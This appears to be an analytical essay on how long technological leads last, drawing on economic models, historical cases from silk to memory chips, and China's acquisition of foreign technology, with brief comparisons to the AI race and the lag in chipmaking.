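In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon suggested why a country's success might itself cause it to lose its lead. Most of the time, technology improves gradually through practice, and the country with the most practice gets further ahead. Occasionally a breakthrough starts a new technology that will eventually be better but is worse at first. Suppose wages in the leading country are 1.5 times those in the lagging one, and a new method starts out 80% as productive as the leader's old one. The leader's firms would lose money by switching. Firms in the lagging country pay lower wages, so they can profit from any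 method more than 67% as productive as the leader's old one. They adopt the new method, get better with practice, and may end up ahead.

Brezis and colleagues assume that all firms in a country share what any of them learns. Each of the leader's firms therefore does better by keeping the old method until the new one is cheaper, so none of them starts using the new one. The paper's example is the 18th-century Dutch, who were rich from shipping, banking and trade and saw little point in spinning cotton. The poorer English took up cotton spinning instead.

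Overtaking in this way requires a large wage gap and a new technology that looks bad to experienced producers, gains little from their experience, and eventually becomes much better. Reasoning models, the last big change in AI, don't fit well because they built on the chips, staff and trained models that the leading laboratories already had. Those laboratories did not have to give up anything that worked, and DeepSeek-R1 came out behind them. Electric cars fit better, since skill in making petrol engines is not much use for making batteries.

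The model also depends on know-how staying inside a country. Brezis and colleagues justify this with a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall about industrial districts, where "the mysteries of the trade become no mystery" because people pick them up from their neighbours. AI researchers publish a lot and sometimes move abroad, so a breakthrough in one country is unlikely to stay there for long. This makes it harder for the leader to build an advantage and for a follower to overtake it and stay ahead.

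These theories are not reliable forecasting tools. Abramovitz reported a widespread belief that Japan was about to overtake the US. Brezis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that this might be happening, when Japan was already entering a long slump.

### Has copying become harder?

All these theories assume that copying is easier than inventing. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this is much less true of advanced weapons than it used to be. The paper disputes the common view in international relations that rising powers can cheaply copy the strongest one.

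Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, followed in October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed 12 years later, in 2017. Even then, Gilli and Gilli argued in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), China still lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software.

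They blame complexity. A modern fighter has very many parts that must work together, and small errors can ruin it. They point out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. The necessary know-how is also largely tacit. In an article for War on the Rocks, a defence website, they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Stolen designs may help, but in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) they argue that China still has to go through long and expensive trial and error before it can build the best weapons. In the catch-up model, complexity has lowered c.

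There are good reasons to doubt that this applies to everything or will last. Fighters are among the hardest things to make. The two followers also differed: Germany made more steel than Britain by 1906 and was close to the frontier in engineering, while China was still a poor country when the F-22 entered service. Some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's eleven must therefore come from absorptive capacity rather than complexity, and China's capacity has grown since. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) noted that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology and warned that "the same may not be true for China". The evidence on fighters is also seven years old.

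AI contains both kinds of technology. Software is much easier to copy than a jet engine, and open weights and distillation make AI models even easier to copy. Training a new frontier model takes tacit skill, but Chinese laboratories have clearly acquired a lot of it.

Chips are more like fighters. SMIC is at least five years behind TSMC, even though it had TSMC's example to follow, state funding and a large home customer in Huawei. In the simple model, a settled lead time is always shorter than 1/c, so a settled lag of five years or more implies that the follower closes less than a fifth of the gap each year.

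## How long did earlier technological leads last?

We can use the catch-up model to estimate how long a lead lasts only if we know how fast followers borrow technology, which we have to estimate from history. The leads in this table lasted from a few years to several thousand. "Years" is the time from the leader's first success to the point where a follower could do much the same.

| Technology | Leader's protection | How it spread | Years | What followed |
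|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk | Secrecy and distance | Monks carried silkworm eggs to Constantinople | 3,000 or more | Europe grew its own silk |
| Porcelain | Secrecy and distance | Experiments in Saxony | About 1,000 | European makers won their home market |
| Cotton-spinning machines | Bans on emigration and exports | Skilled workers left anyway | 19 | Britain stayed the top exporter for over a century |
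| Atomic bomb | Secrecy laws | Soviet research, helped by spies | 4 | The US led in numbers until the late 1970s |
| Computers | Western embargo | Publications, purchases, smuggling | About 8 | The Soviet Union never caught up |
| Memory chips | Almost none | Licences, imported machines, Japanese research | About 11 | Japan overtook the US, then lost to South Korea |
| Weather forecasting by computer | None | Journals and visiting researchers | 4 | Europe overtook the US |

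### Silk, porcelain and cotton

People in China were weaving silk by the third millennium BC. Romans bought it regularly from the first century BC, but Europeans could not make it until about 552, when, according to the historian Procopius, monks brought silkworm eggs to the emperor Justinian. Distance probably protected the secret more than any law did. In a Central Asian legend, a princess smuggles eggs past Chinese border guards, but there is little firm evidence of a Chinese ban.

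Porcelain shows how little a buyer can learn from a product. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, defines technology as the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use a product, and points out that selling the product passes on the technology only if the product reveals that know-how. A porcelain cup doesn't reveal how it was made. Europeans bought Chinese porcelain in bulk from the 16th century, and their potters guessed that it contained glass, but it was made from a white clay and a powdered stone, fired at about 1,300°C. The alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus worked out a version of the recipe in Saxony in 1708, about 1,000 years after China began making porcelain.

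Saxony opened a porcelain factory at Meissen in 1710 and guarded the method closely. By 1719 a runaway worker was making porcelain in Vienna. Saxony had kept the method secret for about ten years, compared with ten centuries in China, mainly because Vienna could hire someone who had done the work.

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading abroad. John Holker, an exile born near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English textile workers for the French government. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the British laws that followed, which forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad and, in a series of acts up to 1786, banned the export of one kind of machine after another.

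Samuel Slater got round these laws by memorizing the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. He had spent nearly seven years in a Derbyshire mill that used them, and some American states were offering rewards for the design, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago* (1990). In 1789 he sailed for America, posing as a farmer. The first lasting American cotton-spinning mill opened at Pawtucket, Rhode Island, in December 1790. Earlier American attempts had failed, according to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the British monopoly lasted 19 years.

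Officials had little hope of catching such people. Samuel Mearbeck, who got his cutlery tools out of England, wrote home that customs officers in Boston asked how he had managed to leave without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse that blames whoever imposes an oath, and they laughed. Jeremy (1977), who uses the letter in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from government records that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. For example, Parliament legalised the emigration of artisans in 1824 but kept the ban on selling machines abroad until 1843. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records a member's complaint in 1826 that the ban was driving the people who made the machines to emigrate.

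American mills processed over 40 times as much cotton in 1835 as in 1790, according to Atlas Obscura, though they started from almost nothing. Britain was still the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth in 1913, so its lead in the trade lasted more than seven times as long as its monopoly on the machines. The lead lasted because British firms kept improving the machines and had the workers, merchants and repair shops to get the most out of them.

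### The bomb and the computer

The US tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949. Congress had made it a crime to share atomic secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years, and in mid-1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

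The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, and other spies had passed on the design. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because the slow part was finding uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium. Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb, a greater advantage than stolen plans, but it gave its own project less money and urgency and didn't have a bomb until 1952.

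A lead in building the bomb is also unusually easy to erode, since the follower only has to make one that works. The US lead in the number of warheads lasted much longer. The US had about 300 in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five, and the Soviets did not catch up until the late 1970s.

The Soviet Union started close behind the West in computers, then fell further behind. Its first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's and one year after America's. In November 1984, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* estimated that the United States led by at least three years in internal memory and more than ten in the best magnetic storage, and predicted that the lead would grow slightly. Gannes (1985), in *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, wrote that the Soviet Union had closed much of its technology gap with the West since 1945 but was now losing ground in microelectronics,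 the field that mattered most.

The US and its allies had embargoed advanced technology since the start of the Cold War through CoCom, a body that agreed lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. The Soviets still learned a great deal about Western computers. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), which draws on declassified archives, reports that Soviet leaders accepted in 1967 that their own measures had failed and the gap was growing. They decided to copy IBM, against the advice of leading scientists who had proposed other options. Other sources date the decision differently. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reported that a senior academician had leaked it around 1964, while the official history puts it in December 1969.

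The Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 to get its software, on which IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years. Goodman saw no effective way for the US to keep these programs from a country with compatible machines. The Soviet bloc's computers did what IBM's did without duplicating the components, and they used adapted versions of IBM's operating systems. Six of the seven models were shown in Moscow in May 1973, about eight years after IBM began deliveries, but the largest went into production only in 1977. Goodman estimates that the copying took as long as IBM's original work. IBM had launched the System/370 in 1970, and prototypes of the Soviet bloc's version appeared in 1978, again about eight years behind. In the catch-up model, a steady lag of that length means the follower closes less than an eighth of the gap each year.

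Goodman blames the Soviet system more than the embargo. A computer factory's most important target was the number of processors it built. Printers and disk drives counted for less, and a manager who beat the target could expect a higher one the next year. Customers had to maintain the machines and write most of the software themselves. They also had no way to tell manufacturers what they needed, whereas customer pressure had driven much of the American industry's progress. The CIA also lists officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. The Soviet system limited the benefits of other imports too. According to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

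Japanese companies also built computers that could run IBM's software, and Goodman calls them the most successful users of that strategy. Its results differed widely between countries. The embargo may still explain part of the difference, because Japanese firms could license American technology and buy American parts.

Whether CoCom worked is still disputed. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) agrees with Goodman that Soviet agents got round the controls by smuggling, espionage and shipping through third countries, and that lack of access is not why the Soviet Union fell behind. The CIA was "consistently bearish" about the embargo's effect, according to a former CIA economist's essay cited in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The best evidence that the controls worked is indirect,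 which is that Moscow lobbied hard against them. The embargo probably lengthened the lag, but it can't have been the main cause. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, but it didn't.

### Memory chips and weather forecasts

The United States lost two technological leads in fields where little of the technology was secret. One was in memory chips. In 1970 the American company Intel began selling the first successful dynamic memory chip, which held about 1,000 bits. American chipmakers sold licences to Japanese firms, partly to get into Japan's protected market, and American toolmakers sold them machines. Between 1976 and 1980 the Japanese government paid part of the cost of a joint research programme for five competing computer makers. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that Japanese memory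 chips failed far less often than American ones. By about 1981 Japanese firms were selling most of the newest generation of chips, which held 64,000 bits. Intel stopped making dynamic memory in 1985, and by the next year Japan had roughly three-quarters of the market.

Washington responded with a 1986 agreement under which Japan was to stop selling chips below cost and buy more foreign ones. In 1987 it imposed tariffs because it thought Japan was not complying. That year the Defense Department also began paying about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. By 1993 the US was again the largest seller of chips, though it never regained its lead in memory. Intel grew rich on processors, and other American firms learned to design chips and leave the manufacturing to companies such as TSMC. South Korea took the memory market from Japan, starting with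 a chip design that Samsung had licensed from the American company Micron in 1983. It is hard to tell how much the 1986 agreement and Sematech contributed to the US recovery, because the move to processors was already under way.

The US openly shared its early methods for forecasting the weather by computer. In 1950 a team led by Jule Charney used the ENIAC, an early American computer, to calculate a forecast from the equations of physics. The work took 33 days and nights, and a 24-hour forecast needed about 24 hours of computing. The team published its method in a Swedish journal. According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025), Sweden made the first regular forecasts this way in 1954, during a military exercise with 45,000 troops. The US followed in 1955, Japan in 1959, Canada in 1963 and the UK in 1965.

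Sweden owed its early start mostly to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist in the US who moved back to Stockholm after the war and invited his foreign colleagues to visit. American export policy also played a part. Washington signalled in 1948 that it would tightly restrict sales of computers, so Sweden built its own, and in 1953 it briefly had the fastest in the world. In the 1960s the US relaxed its controls, and competition from IBM helped to finish off Sweden's computer industry.

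Britain had wartime experience with computers but wanted to support British manufacturers. Its weather service got its own computer in 1959, the same year as Japan's, but the IBM machine the Japanese bought was 40 times as fast.

The American lead then faded over decades. The three American weather services' joint computing unit closed in 1958, and they have run separate forecasting centres ever since. Mass (2006), in *The Uncoordinated Giant*, blamed poor coordination and duplicated work for slow progress. European countries instead set up a shared centre, which issued its first regular forecasts in 1979. Three of its senior founders had begun their careers on Rossby's project. UMAC (2015), an expert review of American forecasting, found that the US was "no longer a world leader", although it had the world's largest research community. In 2019 Mass told Congress that the main American global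 model ranked third or fourth.

Yang also cites a shortage of computing power at the American weather agency, which had eight petaflops to the Europeans' 30 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The US had plenty of fast computers elsewhere. Yang thinks the best AI weather models probably come from Google DeepMind, which an American company owns, so the lead may be moving back to the US.

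### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn used data from 1820 to 2003 on 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, electricity, cellphones and the internet, in 166 countries. For each country and technology, they estimated the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country.

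Records often don't show when a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from the shape of its growth curve there. Use of a technology rises steeply when it is new to a country and then flattens out, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably started late. For steam and motor ships, they estimated starting dates of 1813 for the US, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. They got plausible and precise estimates for 836 of 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies.

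The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010), and the median was 35. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries did. Lags have shortened steadily for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

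*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) updated the work with 31 technologies and 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 for spinning machines to two for 4G. Some of the recent fall must come from the data ending in 2023. 4G appeared in 2009, so its recorded lag can't exceed 14 years in any country, and countries that have yet to adopt it aren't counted. But cars and electricity have had over a century to spread and still show much shorter lags than steamships, so most of the trend is probably real.

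The main limitation of these studies for measuring technological leads is that they track use. A country adopts aviation when its airlines start flying, even if it buys every aircraft abroad, and very few countries can build a jet engine. Adoption lags therefore show how quickly a product spreads when its makers want to sell it, and they understate how long it takes others to learn to make it.

A country's position can change quickly. Japan was as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but it took up 20th-century technologies about as fast as the US. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt inventions from before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did.

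### Which leads lasted

Since industrialisation, exclusive knowledge of a technology has been short-lived, lasting between four and 19 years in these cases, regardless of the law. Longer leads came from doing the same thing better or on a larger scale, and they lasted only while the leader kept improving.

Rapid technological change helped IBM because its rivals in Moscow were copying one product while IBM was already selling the next. Equally rapid change did not help American memory chip makers. Each new generation of memory chips needed new factories, so Japanese firms could skip the old generation and invest heavily at the start of the new one. Rapid change hurts followers that wait to copy the leader's products, but it gives regular openings to those already working on the next generation.

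A lack of tacit knowledge slowed every follower that had only documents or samples. This is why porcelain took so long to copy and why IBM's manuals saved the Soviet bloc so little time. It stopped being much of a barrier as soon as an experienced person went to work for the follower.

Britain tried to keep its people at home and failed. The US mostly let people come and go, and it gained more than it lost. Refugees from Europe, including Fuchs, helped to build the atomic bomb, and almost a dozen of the Japanese students who had pioneered computer forecasting in Tokyo emigrated to American universities. The Soviet Union restricted its own scientists' travel, which kept foreign knowledge out more effectively than it kept secrets in. But openness did not guarantee a lasting lead, since the US fell behind in both memory chips and weather forecasting while remaining open to migrants.

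Size alone did not decide which countries led, though a large population helps a country that can already use what it learns. Sweden was too small to keep a computer industry going against IBM, and America's size helped it pass Britain. But the Soviet Union had more people than the US and fell behind, while Japan had half as many as the US and took over the memory chip market.

That ability to use foreign technology explains better than anything else why some leads lasted longer than others, but the explanation is partly circular. We know that Japan had the ability and the Soviet Union lacked it largely because Japan caught up and the Soviet Union didn't. Even the Soviet Union didn't lack it in every field, since its physicists used foreign technology very well when they built the bomb.

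Seven cases are too few to separate five causes, especially when they are famous cases and not a random sample. Histories of technology transfer mostly cover technology that did transfer, so they tend to miss leads that nobody has broken, such as the West's in jet engines. The cases can still rule out simple laws, because bans have sometimes slowed a rival, big followers have not always won, and a successful copy has not always ended the leader's advantage.

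Like the Soviet Union, China is a military rival under an embargo, with a government that restricts information. In most other ways it is closer to Japan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Soviet bloc traded little with the West, which made CoCom's job easier. China, by contrast, is the world's largest exporter of goods. Its AI companies compete for hundreds of millions of customers, so they get the feedback that Soviet computer factories lacked.

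Japan also had two weaknesses that China doesn't share. It relied on the US for its defence, so Washington could press it into the 1986 agreement, and its population was half of America's, while China's is about four times America's. But Japan, unlike China, could buy any chipmaking machine it wanted.

China's lag in AI models is only months, far shorter than the Soviet lag in computers ever was after the 1950s. Its lag in advanced chipmaking is five to eight years, about the same as the Soviet lag in computers.

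## How did China learn from foreign technology, and where did it fall short?

Unlike Soviet computer factories, Chinese firms had foreign rivals who wanted to sell in their country. From the 1980s the government made many of those rivals share know-how in return for access to the market, a bargain that officials called "market for technology" and economists call quid pro quo. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) write in *Quid Pro Quo* that many developing countries had similar rules by the 1970s and later relaxed them, but China kept its own.

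The bargain paid off much faster in some industries than in others.

| Field | Foreign technology arrives | What Chinese firms achieved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | Contracts of 2004 | Their own 350 km/h design in service, 2017 | 13 |
| Car batteries | Licence from Bell Labs, 1999 | CATL is the world's largest maker, 2017 | 18 |
| Petrol cars | First joint ventures, 1984 | Still a third more faults than joint-venture cars, 2014 | 30, and not level |
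| Jet engines | Rolls-Royce licence, 1975 | A fully Chinese-made copy of that engine, 2003 | 28 |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement, especially for batteries, where Chinese firms learned from several sources at once.

### How the know-how travelled

Carmaking shows how a joint venture passes on technology. High tariffs discouraged foreign carmakers from exporting to China, and the government let them own at most half of a factory there. According to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), the foreign firm typically contributed existing models and know-how, and its Chinese partner contributed money and buildings. Chinese engineers then learned to run foreign production lines, and local suppliers learned to make parts to foreign standards. The Chinese partner often ran a separate factory for cars under its own name,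 which could hire those engineers and buy from those suppliers.

A licence from a foreign firm gives the buyer the right to make a product, along with drawings and perhaps some training. Buying the whole firm also brings its staff and test records. The carmaker Geely bought Volvo Cars from Ford in 2010, and the appliance maker Midea took over the German robot maker Kuka in 2017. Western governments have since tightened their checks on such purchases.

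People returning from abroad brought China some of its most useful knowledge. The engineer Wan Gang worked at Audi in Germany for about a decade before returning around 2000 to lead China's research programme on electric cars. He became science minister in 2007. In 2008 the government launched the Thousand Talents Plan to recruit scientists from abroad.

China also acquired technology without the owner's consent. In the late 1990s Shenyang Aircraft assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence. It then built its own version with Chinese electronics, over Russian objections, but for years it had to keep buying Russian engines because nobody in China could make good enough copies. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal GE Aviation's technology for engine fan blades. He had arranged for a GE engineer to give a talk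 in China and then pressed him for more information.

### High-speed rail

Chinese engineers had tried to build fast trains before the foreign contracts came, so they knew quite well what they were missing. Their China Star reached 321 km/h on a test run in 2002 but was never reliable enough for wide use.

In 2004 the railway ministry invited bids for 140 trains that could run at 200 km/h. Only Chinese factories could bid, and each needed a foreign partner that had agreed to transfer technology. Four foreign firms wanted the work, and the ministry was the only customer. Siemens reportedly asked for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, and won no order. A year later it cut its price to 250 million yuan per train plus €80 million for the technology, and won one.

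Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won the first contracts. Kawasaki and Alstom each shipped three complete trains and parts for six more, which Chinese workers put together. Chinese factories built the other 51 trains in each order, using more local parts as they went.

The foreign firms supplied drawings, manufacturing instructions and training. They held back much of the reasoning behind the designs and some of the software that controls the motors, so Chinese factories could at first build the trains without knowing how to change them. To learn what was missing, railway engineers worked with universities and state laboratories, running their own tests of wheels, noses and power systems at rising speeds.

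Trains from these contracts entered service in April 2007. The Beijing to Tianjin line opened in August 2008 with trains running at 350 km/h, faster than regular service anywhere else. In 2011 Kawasaki complained that China was claiming patents on trains derived from its own, and Chinese officials replied that their engineers had redesigned them. That dispute has mattered less since 2017, when the Fuxing, a train built to Chinese standards, entered service. China's high-speed network passed 50,000 km in 2025, longer than all other countries' networks combined.

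In July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Investigators blamed faulty signalling equipment, which a Chinese institute had designed and the railway ministry had approved too hastily. China's fastest trains then ran at no more than 300 km/h for six years. Chinese manufacturers also long relied on imported axle bearings, small parts that must last for millions of kilometres.

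Other countries would struggle to repeat this. The ministry could play the foreign firms off against one another because it was buying for the largest rail-building programme in the world, which also gave Chinese engineers hundreds of trains to practise on.

### Batteries and electric cars

In batteries the joint-venture rule hardly mattered at first. BYD, which Wang Chuanfu founded in Shenzhen in 1995, couldn't afford the automated production lines that Japanese makers used, so it broke the work into steps that people could do by hand with simple tools. This let it sell mobile phone batteries more cheaply.

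ATL, a Hong Kong company, licensed a lithium battery from Bell Labs in 1999. The batteries swelled after repeated charging, and the licence did not include a fix. ATL's engineers solved the problem by changing the electrolyte, the substance that carries charge between the battery's two ends. In 2011 its co-founder Robin Zeng set up a separate company, CATL, to make batteries for cars.

CATL's first important car customer was BMW's joint venture in China. BMW gave CATL a specification hundreds of pages long and sent engineers to help the company meet it. The venture may therefore have helped CATL more than it helped the Chinese carmaker that owned half of it.

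Most Chinese electric cars now use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described in 1997. They are safer and cheaper than nickel-based batteries but store less energy for their weight. An American firm, A123 Systems, put them into cars early, went bankrupt in 2012, and sold its main business to the Chinese parts maker Wanxiang. Until the main patents expired in 2022, the Western patent holders reportedly let Chinese firms use LFP without a fee if they sold only in China. For a decade, Chinese firms could therefore gain experience in their home market without paying the fees that foreign firms owed.

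Most of the improvements that made LFP batteries attractive came from China. Its firms cut the cost and removed some of the casing between battery cells, so that more of the pack's weight stored energy. BYD's version, the Blade, came out in 2020, and Tesla began using CATL's LFP batteries the same year. State subsidies and Tesla both helped create the demand. Tesla opened a Shanghai factory at the end of 2019 without a Chinese partner, after Beijing had dropped the ownership cap for electric cars. The suppliers that learned to meet Tesla's standards also sold to its Chinese rivals, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

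### Petrol cars and the joint-venture rule

Volkswagen and the American maker of Jeeps formed the first big car ventures with Chinese partners in 1984. The ventures gave China a modern car industry, but one dominated by foreign brands. As late as 2020 Chinese brands had less than 40% of the home market for passenger cars. One explanation is that the Chinese partners received half the profit from selling Volkswagens and Toyotas, so they had little reason to develop their own cars. In 2012 He Guangyuan, a former machinery minister, compared the ventures to opium. Chinese brands now have about two-thirds of the market, mostly thanks to electric cars.

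Bai and colleagues tested how much the Chinese partners in joint ventures learned. They used J.D. Power surveys covering nearly every car model made in China between 2001 and 2014, which recorded fault rates and drivers' ratings for features such as the engine, transmission and interior. The industry then had 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese carmakers that owned part of one, and seven that did not, including BYD.

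The fault rate of Chinese-brand cars fell by more than 75% between 2001 and 2014, but joint-venture cars improved nearly as fast. Chinese brands had 65% more faults than joint-venture cars in 2001 and 33% more in 2014. If joint-venture cars had 100 faults in 2001, Chinese ones had 165. A 75% fall takes the Chinese figure to about 41 in 2014, which puts joint-venture cars at about 31, a fall of almost 70%.

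To separate learning from ordinary progress, Bai and colleagues looked at which features each car was relatively good at. BMW's cars have strong engines and Toyota's use little fuel. If joint ventures pass on knowledge, the own-brand cars of BMW's Chinese partner should have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and those of Toyota's partner should have unusually good fuel economy. The researchers found a small effect of this kind. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some feature, its Chinese partner's models in the same class scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on that feature than other Chinese firms' models did.

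To test whether partners had simply chosen each other for their strengths, Bai and colleagues looked at ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to choose that way. They found the same pattern. In ventures formed after 2000, the partners' strengths were, if anything, opposite at the start and became alike later, which is consistent with learning.

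The knowledge seems to have spread through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers. Using LinkedIn profiles, Bai and colleagues estimate that extra hiring from the joint ventures can explain up to 54% of the effect, and shared suppliers up to 65%. The two channels overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Patents played almost no part. Of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry, 27 came from a joint venture.

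The overall effect was modest. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2025) attributes 8.3% of the Chinese partners' quality improvement from 2001 to 2014 to ownership links. The paper's 2023 draft estimated the extra profit from better cars at 1% to 3.5%. Both figures come from comparing Chinese firms that had a foreign partner with ones that did not, so they exclude anything the whole industry learned from having Volkswagen in the country, which may well have been more. China removed the ownership cap for all passenger cars in 2022, and Bai and colleagues expected Chinese carmakers to lose little from the change.

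### Jet engines

Turbine blades in a modern jet engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with cooling passages inside and a ceramic coating outside. Manufacturers found the right temperatures and timings through decades of failed batches, and an engineer can learn little about them by studying a finished blade.

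Western manufacturers have never traded this part of the engine for market access, and they have been careful with it even among allies. When GE formed CFM with the French company Snecma in 1974, American officials worried about sharing the engine core, which GE had developed for a bomber. GE agreed to build the cores in the United States and ship them to France.

China's longest attempt to learn from licensed technology began in 1975, when it bought the right to make the Rolls-Royce Spey, a British military engine. A factory in Xi'an assembled a few from British parts by about 1980. It could not make the whole engine from Chinese materials until 2003, when the basic design was over 40 years old.

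The C919 airliner uses CFM's LEAP engine, which entered service on other aircraft in 2016. China's state engine maker, AECC, has been developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, and first ran a complete one in 2018. Chinese airlines still fly the C919 on Western engines, so the West's lead is already at least ten years. In May 2025 Washington suspended export licences for C919 engines during a dispute over Chinese rare earths, and restored them in July.

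Several things that helped China in the other industries are missing for airliner engines. Foreign engineers did not work beside Chinese ones on the difficult part. There is no market for a cheap, slightly worse airliner engine, whereas BYD could sell cheap, slightly worse phone batteries and improve with each batch. An engine must also pass years of regulatory testing, and airlines want repair shops all over the world before they will buy one.

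### Who gained from the bargain

Economists who study the whole economy find much larger effects than Bai and colleagues do. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott start from technology capital, their term for know-how that a firm can use in many countries at once. The Minneapolis Fed's *The costs of quid pro quo*, their plain-language account, gives the example of a car design. A firm that enters China can use the same design there and at home, which spreads the design's cost over more sales. But if the firm has to hand the design over, its Chinese partner can use it too.

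Holmes and colleagues built China's demands for technology into a model of several trading economies. Nobody records how much technology China demanded, so they estimated it from actual investment flows. The model fitted the data much better with the demands than without, partly because surprisingly little direct investment flows between China and the US, Japan and Europe (Minneapolis Fed, 2013). They found large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there.

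The method wrongly counts anything else that kept foreign investors away, such as red tape or uncertain courts, as a demand for technology. Still, a large gain for China and a small gain for joint-venture partners can both be true, since the first figure covers the whole economy and the second measures only what the owners of a car venture learned beyond what their Chinese rivals did.

A foreign firm can also profit from a deal that hurts its industry. Suppose four firms compete for a Chinese contract worth 100 in profit, and fulfilling it will create a Chinese rival that costs each of the four 60 in later profit. The winner gains 40 and the other three lose 60 each, so the group loses 140. If the firms expect one of them to accept, each would rather be that firm. The railway ministry's four bidders were in roughly this position.

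### Was it forced?

The Trump administration turned the bargain into a trade dispute. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR) published an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. It charged that China used ownership limits and official approvals to press American firms for technology, that its licensing rules favoured Chinese buyers, that the state steered purchases of American companies, and that its hackers stole trade secrets. The USTR estimated that the harm was at least $50 billion a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

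The accusation about licensing was the easiest to check, because the rules were public. They made a foreign licensor liable if a third party sued over the technology, and gave Chinese licensees ownership of any improvements the licensees made. China repealed both provisions in 2019.

Pressure through approvals is harder to document. Marketplace's *Forced tech transfers happen. But how do they actually work?* describes officials asking for sensitive information orally, behind closed doors, while a firm waits for a permit. Lee Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, told a congressional commission in 2018 that the approval process lacked transparency even in sectors that were officially open, and that state-owned companies could apply the same pressure when they were a foreign firm's customers or partners. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised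 not to make market access depend on technology transfer, but ownership limits, local-content rules and procurement preferences multiplied over the next decade.

The USTR gathered its evidence from a public hearing and about 70 written submissions, according to its *Section 301 Fact Sheet*. Mary Lovely, an economist who testified to the same commission, pointed out that these methods were informal. Companies had reasons to exaggerate to a sympathetic government, but also to keep quiet for fear of Chinese officials. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, about a fifth of member companies said they had been asked to transfer technology in the past year. That figure does not show how many agreed.

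China denies the charge. In CGTN's *Is China really 'forcing' technology transfer from foreign companies?* (2018), the law professor Liu Baocheng said he had searched the regulations and found no article requiring foreign firms to surrender technology. But the complaint is about verbal requests, which would not appear in regulations. The South China Morning Post reported that officials also argued that firms could stay away if they disliked the terms. This argument is stronger, because many firms plainly did profit, but the example of the four bidders shows why an industry can be worse off even when every firm in it signs freely.

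China's payments for foreign intellectual property reached almost $30 billion in 2017, nearly four times the figure a decade earlier and among the highest in the world. Nicholas Lardy, who studies China's economy at the Peterson Institute in Washington, argued that a country that mainly stole or extorted technology would not be paying more for it every year. The economist Daniel Gros similarly argued in *The Myth of China's Forced Technology Transfer* (2018) that critics vastly overestimated both the coercion and its effect on China's economy.

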